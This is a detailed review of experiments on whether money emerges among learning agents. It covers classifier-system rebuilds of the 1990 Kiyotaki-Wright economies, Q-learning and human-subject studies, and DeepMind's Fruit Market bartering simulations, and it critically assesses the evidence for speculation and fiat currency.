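In QuantEcon's run, type 1 agents always held good 2, whereas in the speculative equilibrium they hold good 3 about 29% of the time. If a type 1 agent had obtained good 3, it would have eaten it for no benefit, because its strongest rule for that situation was `## → eat`, which applies to any good. Marimon and colleagues made the same diagnosis in 1990. They argued that the eating rules were too general, so agents ate good 3 too readily and their trading rules never came to reflect what it could buy. They wrote that "patience requires experience" and thought their algorithm had "too little experimentation" to support speculation.

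In the rebuild, the rule `## → eat` had a strength of only 0.17, but that was enough to stop agents from experimenting with good 3, because every other rule for that good was below zero. The strength of a rule for keeping good 3 would drop to about −20 the first time an agent used it, and without random exploration the agent would have no reason to use it again.

More experimentation would not have been enough in the rebuild, however, because too little of the later reward reaches the earlier decision. Once the agent has good 3, the best possible outcome is a trade for good 1 in the next period. The rule for that trade would have a strength of about 159 and would pass back 5% of this, or 8, to the rule for keeping good 3. The keeping rule loses 20 each time it is used, so it would still lose 12 overall even in this case. Eating good 3 and making good 2 loses only 1, so an agent would go on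 eating good 3 however often it tried keeping it.

QuantEcon adds another explanation, which doesn't fit this economy. It suggests that by the time strengths have settled, everyone else has stopped speculating, so speculation is no longer worthwhile. But type 1 agents gain more from speculating when fewer of them do it. The agents missed a gain that was available whatever other type 1 agents did, so A2 is a failure to learn from delayed rewards rather than a failure to coordinate.

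Economy B, which has the reversed production pattern, is a better test of how agents choose between equilibria because it has both kinds. In the fundamental equilibrium, type 3 agents trade good 2 for good 1 and should hold good 1 about 59% of the time. Marimon and colleagues reported 53% after 1,000 periods, and QuantEcon got 63%. With only 50 agents of each type, deviations of this size could easily be due to chance.

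In the original run, though, type 3 agents had refused good 1 at period 500, as they do in the speculative equilibrium. QuantEcon argues that the agents' preference for the fundamental equilibrium therefore does not come only from early short-sightedness, since they had moved away from a speculative pattern. This reading is reasonable but rests on one run. In QuantEcon's own simulation, the shift happened within the first 50 periods. Marimon and colleagues also ran economy B from random rules, and after 2,000 periods type 3 agents held good 1 only 27% of the time. They described this economy as still moving toward the fundamental equilibrium.

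### Money that nobody can eat

Economy C adds fiat money. Marimon and colleagues gave 48 of the 150 agents one unit each at the start. Storing money costs nothing, while storing the three goods costs 9, 14 and 29. After 1,250 periods, every type of agent held money much of the time, both in the original and in the rebuild.

These holdings are weak evidence. Agents can't eat or destroy the money, and the three types are equally large, so their average holding has to be 48/150, or 0.32, whatever the agents do. The money also started with randomly chosen agents, so each type would hold about a third of it even if nobody traded. Evidence that it works as money has to come from the trades.

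QuantEcon does show money changing hands in both directions for every type. It argues that if such an object circulates, "it can only be because agents have discovered that other agents will take it." But storage costs offer a simpler explanation. An agent that swaps a good for money saves between 9 and 29 every period until it spends the money. Suppose agents follow one rule: take the good you eat, and otherwise take anything that costs less to store than what you have. They would accept money for every good, and they would spend it on food, without any idea that it could be resold. Solving for the long-run holdings of such a population gives figures close to those in the rebuild:

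| Share of each type holding money | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade at all | about 32% | about 32% | about 32% | 32% |
| Agents that only save storage costs | 26% | 31% | 38% | 32% |
| QuantEcon, period 1,250 | 22% | 37% | 37% | 32% |
| Marimon and colleagues, period 1,250 | 46% | 28% | 21% | 32% |

The match shows that agents can produce this result without learning about resale. It doesn't prove that they used this rule, and the original figures fit the rule less closely. The gap in storage costs works much like a bonus for each shell an agent holds, so the shells would not count as an emergent currency.

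The rules at the end of QuantEcon's run suggest another problem, which is that the agents had not learned to accept money in particular. An agent holding its own product would accept any object, including money. For goods this is harmless, since the agent can eat whatever it receives and make its product again. The agents were choosier about spending money. Type 2 agents gave it up only for good 2, which they eat, though type 1 and type 3 agents would each also spend it on one good that was no use to them.

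A stronger test would make money more costly to store than any of the goods. Agents would then take an immediate loss whenever they accepted money, and would have to learn that it is worth holding for what it can buy later. Fiat money can keep its value in theory despite storage costs, but agents in economy A2 faced the same kind of loss and did not accept it.

### Fifty agents with one set of rules

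The shared rules also make it easier for agents to coordinate. An economy of 150 agents has only three learners, one for each type. When one type 1 agent finds that a rule earns more reward, the other 49 follow the updated rule too. If each agent learned alone, the first to try a token would probably meet partners that still refused it, and might abandon it before they began to accept it. With shared rules, acceptance can jump by a third of the population after a single update, which is often enough to pass a tipping point.

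Sharing also gives each rule far more experience than one agent could collect. In economy A1, type 1's main trading rule was used 8,343 times in 1,000 periods, or about 167 times per agent. QuantEcon says that sharing rules saves computation but makes all the agents of a type experiment at the same time. Anyone studying how a currency spreads would want to give each agent its own rules, because shared rules leave out most of the process in which one trader's acceptance of a good leads another to accept it.

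### An economy without a known solution

Economy D has five goods and five types of agent, and Marimon and colleagues had not worked out its equilibrium in advance. They wanted to use the agents' behavior to find a candidate equilibrium, which someone could then verify mathematically. Each type carries 180 of the 1,458 trading rules that are possible with three-digit codes, so the genetic algorithm has to find useful ones. The agents mostly traded for the good they eat or for goods with lower storage costs, but they also made a few speculative trades. For example, type 2 agents sometimes traded good 1 for good 3, because type 3 agents would give them good 2 for good 3.

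In the last 200 periods of QuantEcon's run, agents received the good they eat in 36% of exchanges, a good with a lower storage cost in another 30%, and neither in the remaining 34%. QuantEcon explains that many exchanges in this last group make no difference to the agent's payoff, because it can eat the useless good and make its own product again. This is the same loophole as before, and it means that many of the recorded trades provide no evidence about money.

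The economy had not clearly settled either. At period 500, type 5 agents spent 97% of the time holding good 1, but at period 2,000 they spent 95% of the time holding good 2. Across the ten periods QuantEcon printed, the number of meals ranged from 5 to 26 in a population of 250. These results may give a theorist ideas, but they only weakly support QuantEcon's conclusion that "the method scales."

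### Agents that look ahead

If the classifier systems failed at speculation because they learn only from past payoffs, agents that simulate the future might do better. A notebook called *Money as a Medium of Exchange* tries this with a method modeled on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It is part of a replication project, *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, which also rebuilds all eight of the 1990 economies. The project lists a quality assessment dated February 2026, but the notebook has not been peer reviewed.

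For each situation an agent could face, the notebook simulates 200 futures of 15 periods each. Neural networks suggest which option to try first. The search then picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 2\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N+1}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the option's average return so far, or zero if it is untried, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of simulations already run and $n(a)$ is the number that used this option. The agent's policy moves 30% of the way toward whatever the search preferred, and the cycle repeats 40 times.

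The notebook reports that economy A1 reached the fundamental equilibrium and that A2 came close to the speculative one. It presents the A2 result as its most interesting finding, because looking ahead seemed to overcome the classifier systems' short-sightedness. If that were right, type 1 agents would have learned to accept a costly good in order to resell it, which QuantEcon's classifier systems did not do in the same economy.

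The learned policies don't support this. Type 1 agents holding good 2 accepted good 3 only 31% of the time, and they accepted good 1, the only good they can eat, 10% of the time. They held a lot of good 3 partly because they rarely traded good 2 for food. The speculative equilibrium should produce about 36 meals a period, but the ten periods printed from this run averaged fewer than 5. Even in A1, the average was 11 meals, compared with 25 in theory.

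The search formula probably explains much of this. The bonus for trying a neglected option never exceeds about 28, while one meal in A2 is worth 500 before discounting. If the first option happens to lead to a meal in its first simulation, the search may never try the other one. The training log fits this explanation. From round 4 to round 18, type 1's probability of accepting its own food fell by about 30% each round, from 0.52 to almost zero, as it would if the search used nearly all its simulations on refusing.

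The notebook's test for speculation is also wrong. It labels an economy speculative only if at least two types of agent often hold a good that costs more to store than the one they produce. In this economy's speculative equilibrium only type 1 does so, so the notebook would label it "Mixed". In the notebook's A2 run, the second type was type 3, whose agents held good 2, which never happens in the speculative equilibrium.

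Some of the notebook's design choices also make the agents' task easier than it was in 1990. In the simulated futures, the agent always eats its own good. This is the right decision, so fixing it in advance makes the estimates less noisy, but the 1990 agents had to discover it. The networks also begin with training that favours the agent's own good and anything cheaper to store, including fiat money. The notebook's claim that its agents learn purely from interacting with each other is therefore too strong.

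The assumption about trading partners matters more for money. In the simulated futures, partners accept a trade with a probability between 0.1 and 0.95, whatever they do in the actual economy. According to the code, this is meant to prevent a collapse in coordination, but an experiment on money should allow that outcome. In the small model of a single token, with the same discount factor of 0.95, an acceptance rate of 10.5% was enough to make the token worth taking. By that measure, the 10% floor is almost enough to make agents take a token even if nobody in the actual economy accepts it.

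The notebook reports that fiat money emerged in economy C, on the grounds that average holdings exceed 20%. With 48 units among 150 agents, the average is always 32%, so this test can't fail. The policies are somewhat better evidence. Agents holding their own product accepted money between 71% and 81% of the time, and far less often accepted a good that was costlier to store. But their initial training also favoured this behaviour, and the floor on acceptance means that their search always assigns money some value, even if every other agent refuses it.

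## What makes money appear, fail to appear or collapse?

Later researchers changed the design of the 1990 economies by varying how patient the agents are, how they learn, what they know about the market and how they find partners.

### Patience

In Shinohara's *Emergence and collapse of money in a trade system* (2003), money appears only when agents are moderately patient. The model has 20 agents and 20 goods. Agent 1 eats good 1 and makes good 2, agent 2 eats good 2 and makes good 3, and so on around the circle to agent 20, which makes good 1. No two agents want each other's products, and storage is free.

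The agents act one at a time, in random order. On its turn, an agent looks through the whole population for partners who have something it values more than its own good and who want what it has. It swaps with the one whose good it values most. If it gets the good it eats, it receives a reward of 1 and makes a new unit of its product. It then updates its value for the good it started the turn with:

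$$V(g) \leftarrow V(g) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(g') - V(g)\,]$$

Here $g$ is that good, $g'$ is the good the agent received in exchange, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.005, so each experience moves the estimate 0.5% of the way toward the new evidence. The agent's food always has a value of 1, and its own product always has a value of 0.1, which stands for the labor of making it. All other values start at random between 0 and 1, so an agent at first prefers about 90% of unfamiliar goods to its own product and has to learn which ones to refuse.

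With a discount factor of 0.2, the agents kept their products and asked only for food. Nobody traded or ate. At 0.33, agents with all sorts of goods asked for good 8, and agents with good 8 asked for all sorts of goods. Some agents with good 8 kept it, which Shinohara describes as saving. Money appeared only between about 0.26 and 0.4. It collapsed from 0.4 upward, and at 0.9 the agents asked for many different goods in no clear pattern.

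The result at 0.33 is better evidence of emergent money than anything in economy A1, because only one agent eats good 8, the others save no storage costs by taking it, and each agent learns separately. But Shinohara shows only one day of trading for each of the three discount factors, doesn't say how many runs there were, and never tests whether agents would stop taking good 8 if others refused it.

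Agents seem to barter at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.2$ because they fail to discover money. An established money would be worth accepting even then. If an agent could exchange good 8 for food on half its attempts, the update rule would give good 8 a value of about 0.6, far more than the 0.1 of the agent's own product. Before a money is established, however, an agent may need several trades to turn an unfamiliar good into food, and each extra trade multiplies the good's value by $\gamma$. A good that needs two extra trades is worth only 0.04 at $\gamma = 0.2$, so the agent refuses it, but 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.33$, just enough to accept.

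Above a discount factor of 0.4, Shinohara says, the economy turns into a "reciprocal community". The journal version, *物々交換経済と互恵社会の間に出現する貨幣交換システム* (Shinohara, 2005; roughly, "A monetary exchange system that appears between a barter economy and a reciprocal society"), describes agents that give others what they produce and receive what they consume. The 2003 paper doesn't derive this, but its update rule suggests an explanation. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a good that needs 20 extra trades is worth 0.12, so agents prefer almost anything to their own product. The agent that makes your food will then trade it for whatever you have, so you don't need good 8 to buy it. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the change is sudden or why it happens at 0.4.

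If this explanation is right, money collapses because agents have come to accept every good, and trade can go on without money. The word "reciprocal" may also be too strong. These agents attach values to goods and don't remember their partners, so they can't favor generous partners or punish those who only take.

People seem to prefer money to gift-giving. Duffy and Puzzello (2013) had human subjects play a model in which sufficiently patient traders could use money or give each other gifts. Some gift-giving equilibria were better for everyone than the monetary one, but subjects avoided them and used money.

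### Tokens with no use

Good 8 is food for one agent, but in *Learning to Use Money through Reinforcement Learning*, Flynn (2023) tried tokens that no agent can eat. The paper is a student engineering project from Victoria University of Wellington. It builds on work by Flynn's supervisors, Marcus Frean and Stephen Marsland, who calculated when two strangers can safely swap goods if they know all the rules in advance. Flynn's agents instead had to learn by trial and error.

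In the swapping model, agents meet in random pairs. One is hungry and has a drink, and the other is thirsty and has food. They take turns, and on each turn an agent can grip or release either item or the other agent, pass, or leave with what it is holding. Neither can leave while one is gripping the other or while both are gripping the same item. This protects each agent from a partner who would leave with both items. Agents get a reward if they leave with what they need, and lose a little for each step of the meeting.

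The agents use Q-learning, a common method in which an agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, its estimates of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term with the maximum is the agent's estimate of the best it can do from the next situation, $s'$. Shinohara's rule works much the same way, but it has one value for each good, whereas Q-learning has one for each action in each situation.

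This standard update didn't work when two agents took turns. If an agent releases the food and its partner then picks it up, the partner's move changes the first agent's situation, but the first agent learns nothing from the change because it took no action. Rewards that depend on the partner's response never reach the decision that prompted it. Flynn first recorded the partner's moves as if the waiting agent had chosen to pass. This made passing look so valuable that agents passed forever when they should have left. The final version credits an agent's last action with everything that happens until its next one:

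$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\sum_{i=0}^{n}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^{n+1}\max_{a} Q(s_{t+n+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of times the partner's moves changed the situation in between. With this rule, populations of two, four and eight agents all learned to swap food for drink safely.

In the token model, one agent in each pair is hungry and the other has food but isn't hungry. A hungry agent that leaves without food gets a large penalty. Half the agents start with a token, which gives no reward but carries over between meetings. Populations of four and eight agents learned to trade food for tokens, but the population of two did not, and its agents' actions looked random.

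Flynn attributes the success to the tokens' persistence. That is plausible, since a token that vanished after each meeting couldn't be spent later, but no run had tokens that vanished. The runs compared only population sizes, and training length varied too, from 100,000 meetings for two agents to 150,000 for four and 200,000 for eight. The pair's failure might be due to the smaller population or the shorter training. Flynn also doesn't say how much reward a seller gives up by parting with food when it isn't hungry. If that is close to nothing, an agent might hand over its food just to end the meeting sooner, and the trade would be weak evidence that it valued the token.

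Experiments with people come closer to isolating the effect of tokens. In *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* (Camera and Casari, 2014), subjects could help an anonymous partner at a loss to themselves. A norm of mutual help could have sustained cooperation, but none emerged. When the researchers added worthless tokens, subjects began to exchange help for tokens and cooperated more. Jiang, Norman and colleagues found in *Is Money Essential?* that such tokens raised output in economies where using them was an equilibrium, but not in others.

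The timing of a token's introduction may also matter. Duffy and Puzzello, in *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, found that tokens made human subjects better off when available from the start, but not when introduced unexpectedly after a period without them. Flynn suggests teaching agents to barter and then gradually replacing the drinks with tokens, but the human result is a reason to doubt that the replacement would be easy.

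### Learning from missed chances

Like the classifier systems in economy A2, people have difficulty accepting a good that costs more to store. In Ochs and Duffy's (1999) *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, subjects traded in a version of the Kiyotaki-Wright economy. They strongly favored fundamental strategies, even where speculation would have yielded higher payoffs, and their choices depended mainly on their own past payoffs.

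Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Emergence of Money*, asked what kind of learning could produce this behavior. Each of their 53 participants played a type 1 agent, which eats good 1 and makes good 2, for 200 rounds alongside 479 programmed agents that followed the speculative equilibrium from the start. Storage costs were 1, 4 and 9 points for goods 1, 2 and 3, and a meal was worth 100. A participant who held good 3 instead of good 2 therefore lost 5 more points a round, but the better chance of a meal was worth about 14, so a participant who understood this would have accepted good 3 every time.

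On average they accepted it 39% of the time. Lefebvre and colleagues split them into those who speculated more than half the time and those who didn't. As both groups learned, the rate rose from 43% at the first opportunity to 86% at the last among the speculators, and fell from 34% to 9% among the rest.

The researchers fitted two learning models to these choices. One is ordinary Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, in which an estimate moves toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Suppose a participant has good 2 and is offered good 3. The estimates start at the immediate payoffs, −4 for refusing and −9 for accepting. The participant accepts, pays 9 points, and next meets a type 3 agent with good 1. Trading for good 1 would bring 96 points, the 100 for the meal less 4 for storing the new unit of good 2. With a learning rate of 0.25 and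 a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for accepting good 3 becomes

$$-9 + 0.25\,[\,-9 + 0.9 \times 96 - (-9)\,] = 12.6$$

Accepting now looks much better than refusing. If the next partner had offered no way to get good 1, the estimate would have dropped to about −11. Either way, the participant has to accept good 3 at least once, while it still looks like the worse choice, to learn anything about it.

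The other model learns from opportunity costs, the rewards missed by having the wrong good. It keeps a value for having each of the two goods a type 1 agent can store. When a trade fails, it subtracts what the other good could have earned in the same meeting. Suppose the participant still has good 2 and meets the type 3 agent with good 1. The type 3 agent refuses, because it wants good 3. The participant pays 4 points for storage and has missed 96. If the value of having good 2 starts at −4 and the learning rate for missed chances is 0.2, it becomes

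$$-4 + 0.2\,[\,-4 - 96 - (-4)\,] = -23.2$$

Good 3 is still valued at −9, so the participant now prefers it without ever having had it. Good 3 also loses value through missed opportunities, but less often. In a third of all meetings, someone with good 2 misses a meal they could have bought with good 3, while the reverse happens in about a fifth. In theory, these same two probabilities determine whether speculation is worthwhile.

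The opportunity-cost model fitted the speculative choices better than Q-learning did. The researchers estimated that it was the better description for 78% of participants. Speculators accepted good 3 in 77% of cases, while the opportunity-cost model predicted 76% and Q-learning predicted 67%. The learning rate for missed chances averaged 0.21 among speculators and 0.05 among the others, but the models' other settings hardly differed between the groups.

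However, the opportunity-cost model has an advantage because the researchers built part of the task's structure into it. They programmed it to identify when the participant is choosing which good to store and to calculate what the other good would have fetched. Lefebvre and colleagues say that the model would not transfer easily to other tasks, and that some people may use both kinds of learning.

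The design also leaves out the hardest part of creating a currency, which is agreeing on one. Good 3 was already circulating when each participant arrived, and the programs would go on accepting it whatever the participant did. Lefebvre and colleagues chose this design to reduce a problem of learning and coordination to one of learning alone. The experiment therefore shows how newcomers come to use an existing money.

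### What traders know about the market

Participants in both of these experiments could see statistics on the whole economy. In *Coordination over a unique medium of exchange under information scarcity* (Nioche, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), participants learned only whether their own attempts to trade had succeeded.

Storage costs nothing in this economy, and each pair of goods has its own market. In each round, a trader chooses which good to ask for in exchange for the one it has, goes to the market for that pair and waits for a random match. With three goods, one type of agent makes good 3 and eats good 1, another makes good 1 and eats good 2, and a third makes good 2 and eats good 3. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents that make good 2 would use good 1 as their medium of exchange.

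The study began with simulated agents that estimate the success rate of each kind of trade from their own attempts and prefer the route to food that seems quickest. If an agent estimates that direct trades succeed 25% of the time, it expects to wait four rounds. If it estimates that each step of a two-step indirect route succeeds 60% of the time, it expects that route to take about 3.3 rounds and chooses it instead. Every estimate starts at 100%, so all the agents try direct trade first.

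In more than 10,000 simulations with three goods, the agents that make good 2 used good 1 as a medium of exchange most when there were about twice as many of them as of each other type. This may be because everyone can then trade every round. With 18 of them and nine of each other type, half of the 18 can offer good 2 to the nine agents that make good 1, while the other half offer good 1 to the nine that eat it. With ten agents of each type, only five of those that make good 2 could make each kind of offer, so half of the other agents, which trade directly, would fail to trade each round and have a reason to look for another route.

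With three goods, people behaved similarly to the simulated agents. Thirty subjects played 50 rounds in an economy with equal numbers of each type, and 36 played 50 rounds in the one with 9, 9 and 18. Subjects who made good 2 asked for good 1 significantly more often in the uneven economy. With four goods and another 100 subjects, uneven numbers made no significant difference, though the simulated agents had settled on good 1 in that case too.

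Nioche and colleagues also simulated agents with the learning settings that best fitted each person. With four goods, these agents, like the people, failed to settle on a shared medium of exchange within 50 rounds. Over 500 rounds, uneven numbers led them to use good 1. This suggests that the subjects ran out of time, but nobody has tested this with people. The experiment also had only one economy under each condition. The statistical tests treat each subject as a separate observation, even though subjects in the same economy were responding to one another, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the result with three goods.

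Learners with only local information can thus move toward a common medium when the mix of traders favors it. In *A Search-Theoretic Classroom Experiment with Money* (Hazlett, 2003), which is based on Ochs and Duffy's experiment, students also start using a consumption good as money without being told to. But students and paid subjects, like the inmates of the prisoner-of-war camp, already know what money is.

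### Partners who come back

In all of these experiments, agents can, or must, find new partners. Moran and Ianni let agents return to previous trading partners in *Money Networks in Kiyotaki-Wright Model*, which they mark as preliminary and incomplete.

Each agent starts with equal weights on all the others. When it picks a partner, it doubles that partner's weight if they trade and halves it if they don't, then rescales all its weights to add up to 1. In a population of 30, the chance of picking a particular partner starts at 1 in 29, or 3.4%. It rises to 53% after five successes in a row with that partner and to 90% after eight. A single failure then lowers it only to 82%.

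Most agents ended up with one regular partner. The share of meetings that led to a trade rose from about 20% to just over 60% in populations of both 30 and 300 agents. This took fewer than 100 rounds with 30 agents and more than 500 with 300.

But these agents learn only whom to trade with. Moran and Ianni fixed the trading rules at the fundamental equilibrium, so type 2 agents accepted good 1 as money from the first round, and it did not have to emerge. The results show that trading with regular partners can make an existing medium of exchange much more efficient. Regular partners could also make a new medium less likely to appear, if agents that remember their partners rely on gifts or credit instead.

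### Comparing the experiments

These learners came to accept a medium only when rewards from later trades influenced their decision to accept it. Shinohara's impatient agents discounted those rewards too heavily, Flynn's agents couldn't learn to cooperate until the learning update carried rewards back across the partner's moves, and many of Lefebvre and colleagues' participants gave too little weight to the meals they had missed. Learners can therefore fail to discover a medium that everyone would benefit from using.

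Beyond this, the experiments are hard to compare, partly because they start from such different positions:

| | Who was learning | Did others accept the medium at the start? | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinohara | All 20 agents | Often, because values were random | Discount factor |
| Flynn | All 2, 4 or 8 agents | Only by chance | Population size and length of training |
| Lefebvre and colleagues | One person among 479 programs | Yes | The learning model fitted to the choices |
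| Nioche and colleagues | All 30 to 60 people in an economy | Only if other people chose to | Number of goods and mix of types |
| Moran and Ianni | All agents, but only about partners | Yes | How agents find partners |

In the small model of a single token, a trader with a discount factor of 0.5 should refuse the token even if everybody else takes it, yet Shinohara's agents use money at 0.33. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Shinohara's agents give up a product worth a tenth of a meal, while the trader in the small model gives up four tenths. Shinohara's agents can also search the whole population for a willing partner each turn, whereas the trader meets one seller at random.

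The number of goods is also a poor guide to whether money appears. Shinohara's agents settled on one medium out of 20 goods, while Nioche and colleagues' human subjects failed to settle on one out of four. The subjects had to choose a market without knowing who would be there, lost a round whenever they found nobody, and had only 50 rounds. Any of these differences could explain the different results, and neither experiment varied them with human subjects.

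Every trade in these five experiments is also one unit for one unit, so none of their media could pass the price test.

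## Do deep reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds get beyond barter?

Deep reinforcement learning agents have learned to barter, to change their terms when a good becomes scarce, and even to buy goods for resale. But they did not adopt a currency in either of the two main experiments on the subject, from 2022 and 2023. In these experiments, each agent's policy is a neural network that starts with random settings and steers a figure around a map. The learners described so far mostly had to decide which trades to make and with whom. These agents also have to find food, carry it, and get close to someone who wants it before their first trade.

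### The Fruit Market

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind built a world called the Fruit Market for *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Ten agents share a grid of apple trees, banana trees and rings of water for episodes of 1,000 steps. Five are apple farmers, who always succeed in picking ripe apples but have only a 5% chance per step of picking ripe bananas. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The five banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes, so every agent does best by picking one fruit and eating the other.

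An agent loses 0.25 reward for each tile it walks and 1 for each step it spends in water. If it has not eaten for 30 steps, it loses 1 a step until it eats. It sees a patch of the map in front of it, the fruit it is carrying, and any offers from agents within four tiles.

An agent trades by posting an offer such as "two apples for one banana". There are 18 possible offers, one for each combination of one to three apples and one to three bananas in each direction. The offer stays up until the agent trades, changes it or cancels it. Two offers are compatible if each agent would give at least as much as the other wants. When agents with compatible offers come within four tiles of each other, the environment swaps their fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up its own. It matches the most generous offers first and moves the smallest quantities that satisfy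 both sides.

Each experiment trained 16 agents in 800 parallel copies of the world until the average agent had completed about 800,000 episodes. Every agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience. Because the agents learned separately, the results are more informative than those of the 1990 simulations, where one agent's discovery immediately changed the behavior of 49 others.

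### An offer that nobody answers

A farmer gains nothing by posting an offer unless someone nearby posts a compatible one. Agents that have not learned to trade post compatible offers only by accident, so a farmer that starts making offers early gets no reward and may well stop. The farmer also needs fruit to offer, but agents first learn that eating fruit brings reward, and an agent that eats everything it picks has nothing left to trade.

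The Fruit Market's matching rule makes trades by chance much more common. Suppose an apple farmer randomly picks one of the nine offers that give apples, and a banana farmer randomly picks one of the nine that give bananas. Of the 81 combinations, 36 are compatible but only 9 are exact opposites, so the farmers would trade 44% of the time under this rule, compared with 11% if the offers had to match exactly.

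The clearest sign that partners are the obstacle comes from a test with a higher penalty for walking. At a penalty of 1 per tile, agents hardly traded. Johanson and colleagues then put a trading post in the middle of the map that was always ready to buy and sell apples at a fixed ratio. With the same penalty, agents now learned to trade reliably. The post made trade easier in several ways. It never ran out of fruit, it never moved, and, unlike the other agents, it didn't have to learn how to respond to an offer.

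Hunger mattered even more. When the researchers removed the hunger penalty, which trained agents avoid almost completely, trade almost disappeared and the agents earned less in total. Apple farmers spent their time slowly picking bananas for themselves and carried less than one of each fruit on average. The researchers considered two explanations: farmers were eating their fruit too quickly to try trading it, or they were growing the wrong fruit. To test these, they left the penalty off but prevented farmers from picking the fruit they preferred. Trade then appeared after about 30 million steps, slightly later than with hunger. Before then, the farmers grew plenty of the right fruit but ate it almost immediately. Both explanations seem partly right.

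The abstract lists "ability to consume tradable goods" as something the researchers varied, but apples and bananas remained edible in all the reported tests. The hunger tests come closest, but they don't show whether agents would find it easier or harder to learn about a useless token than about fruit. It might be easier because, as Johanson and colleagues point out, an agent can't be tempted to eat a coin. But hunger gave the farmers a reason to carry spare fruit before they knew anything about trade, and nothing similar would lead them to pick up a token.

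The learning algorithm mattered too. The main experiments used V-MPO, a method from 2019. With A2C, a method from 2016 that earlier research on social dilemmas had used successfully, only half of the 16 agents ever scored above −970, the score of an agent that stands still and starves. The A2C agents didn't trade, though they had usually traded a little in smaller and simpler versions of the world. A failure to trade may therefore be due more to the learning algorithm than to the economy.

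Finally, the researchers tried other ways of trading. Where the table gives a number of runs, they varied how common apple and banana trees were, with a new population each time:

| How agents could trade | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Compatible offers, the most generous first (the standard rule) | About 250 trades an episode when both fruits were equally common |
| Only exactly opposite offers | Almost no trade in 4 of 14 runs, and unpredictable ratios in the rest |
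| Offers built up one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 runs, at close to one for one |
| Standard offers, plus an action that accepts the best offer nearby | In all 14 runs, one kind of farmer made the offers and the other kind accepted them |
| Giving fruit to a neighbor or dropping it on the ground | Agents almost immediately stopped using these actions |

Adding an action for accepting offers increased the number of trades, but it also let one side exploit the other. When apples and bananas were equally common, banana farmers made all the offers and earned almost 1,500 an episode, while apple farmers earned just over 1,000. Without the action, both had earned about 1,000. In all 14 runs, the terms shifted in favor of the farmers who made the offers. Johanson and colleagues think that accepting is easier to learn than offering, so farmers who settle on it early let the others demand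 more. The same action could also complicate an experiment with tokens, because agents may take tokens only because they have learned to accept whatever is offered, not because they can resell them.

### Terms that follow scarcity

In the Fruit Market, unlike in the earlier experiments, agents could vary the quantities they traded. When the two fruits were equally common, the agents moved from trading one for one to two for two, then briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally settled on three for three, which moves more fruit in each trade. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas, or 0.67 bananas per apple. When banana trees were twice as common, the rate was 1.5 bananas per apple.

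The rewards did not require these ratios, since trading at any possible ratio would have been better for both sides than not trading. Even at the worst available terms, an apple farmer gives up three apples, worth 3 to it in total, and gets a banana worth 8. The population could therefore have stayed at one for one whatever grew on the map.

Tastes had much less effect than scarcity. When the researchers raised banana farmers' reward for apples from 8 to 40, apple farmers grew no more apples and banana farmers gave no more bananas for them. The researchers had expected banana farmers to outbid one another. When they raised the reward for everyone, the price of apples changed, but production hardly did, and apple farmers ate many of their own apples.

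These ratios are real terms of trade, but they provide little evidence on the price test. A world with two goods has only one ratio, which can equally well be written as bananas per apple or apples per banana.

### Buying apples to sell them

Some agents in the Fruit Market learned to buy fruit in order to sell it again. To give them the chance, Johanson and colleagues made a map with three regions side by side. Nine in ten trees in the left region were apple trees, nine in ten in the right region were banana trees, and the middle region had equal numbers of both. Four agents lived in each region.

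When the agents could walk anywhere, they traded one apple for one banana across the whole map. When thick walls cut the regions off, agents in the left region settled on three apples for one banana, and those in the right region settled on one apple for three bananas. Thin walls kept agents in their own regions but let them trade with anyone close enough on the other side. An apple then traded for about two-thirds of a banana at the left wall and one and a half bananas at the right wall.

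Agents in the middle could have bought cheap apples on the left and sold them on the right, but at first they just sold what they grew. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the middle region's trees, four of the eight agents trained for that region learned to buy the fruit they specialized in growing as well as sell it, and a fifth agent began to do so late in training. With nine-tenths of the trees gone, six of the eight did so. None did when half or more of the trees remained, or when there were no walls.

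In the run with a quarter of the trees, one apple farmer in the middle region picked 51.3 apples in an average episode and bought another 56.8 for 18.9 bananas. It ate 2.5 apples and sold 103.1 for 154.6 bananas. It therefore bought three apples for one banana on one side of the region and sold three apples for four and a half bananas on the other.

This is indirect exchange. A banana is worth 8 to an apple farmer and three apples are worth 3, so the farmer loses 5 unless it resells the apples. Hunger can't explain the purchases either, because the farmer ate so few apples. The classifier systems of 1990 had failed at this kind of trade, where an agent takes a loss now to make a better trade later. The apple farmers who learned it early earned 22% more than the other two, and the banana farmers who learned it earned 32% more than those who didn't. These percentages are rough because they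 come from one population with four agents in each group.

But the apples were not working as money. The farmer started with bananas and ended with more bananas, and the apples ended up with a banana farmer who wanted to eat them. In that respect the farmer resembled a type 1 speculator in the three-good economy, who sells good 3 to agents who eat it. The agents also didn't need money, because every apple farmer wanted bananas and every banana farmer wanted apples, so any two farmers of different kinds who met had a double coincidence of wants.

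For the same reason, we can't identify a currency by checking whether one good was accepted in most trades, because every trade exchanged apples for bananas. The share of purchases made for resale would be a more useful measure. Johanson and colleagues don't report it, but their totals imply that in the run with a quarter of the trees, agents in the middle region resold between 16% and 22% of the fruit they bought. They ate most of the rest. Nobody tested whether the carriers would stop buying apples if agents on the right refused them.

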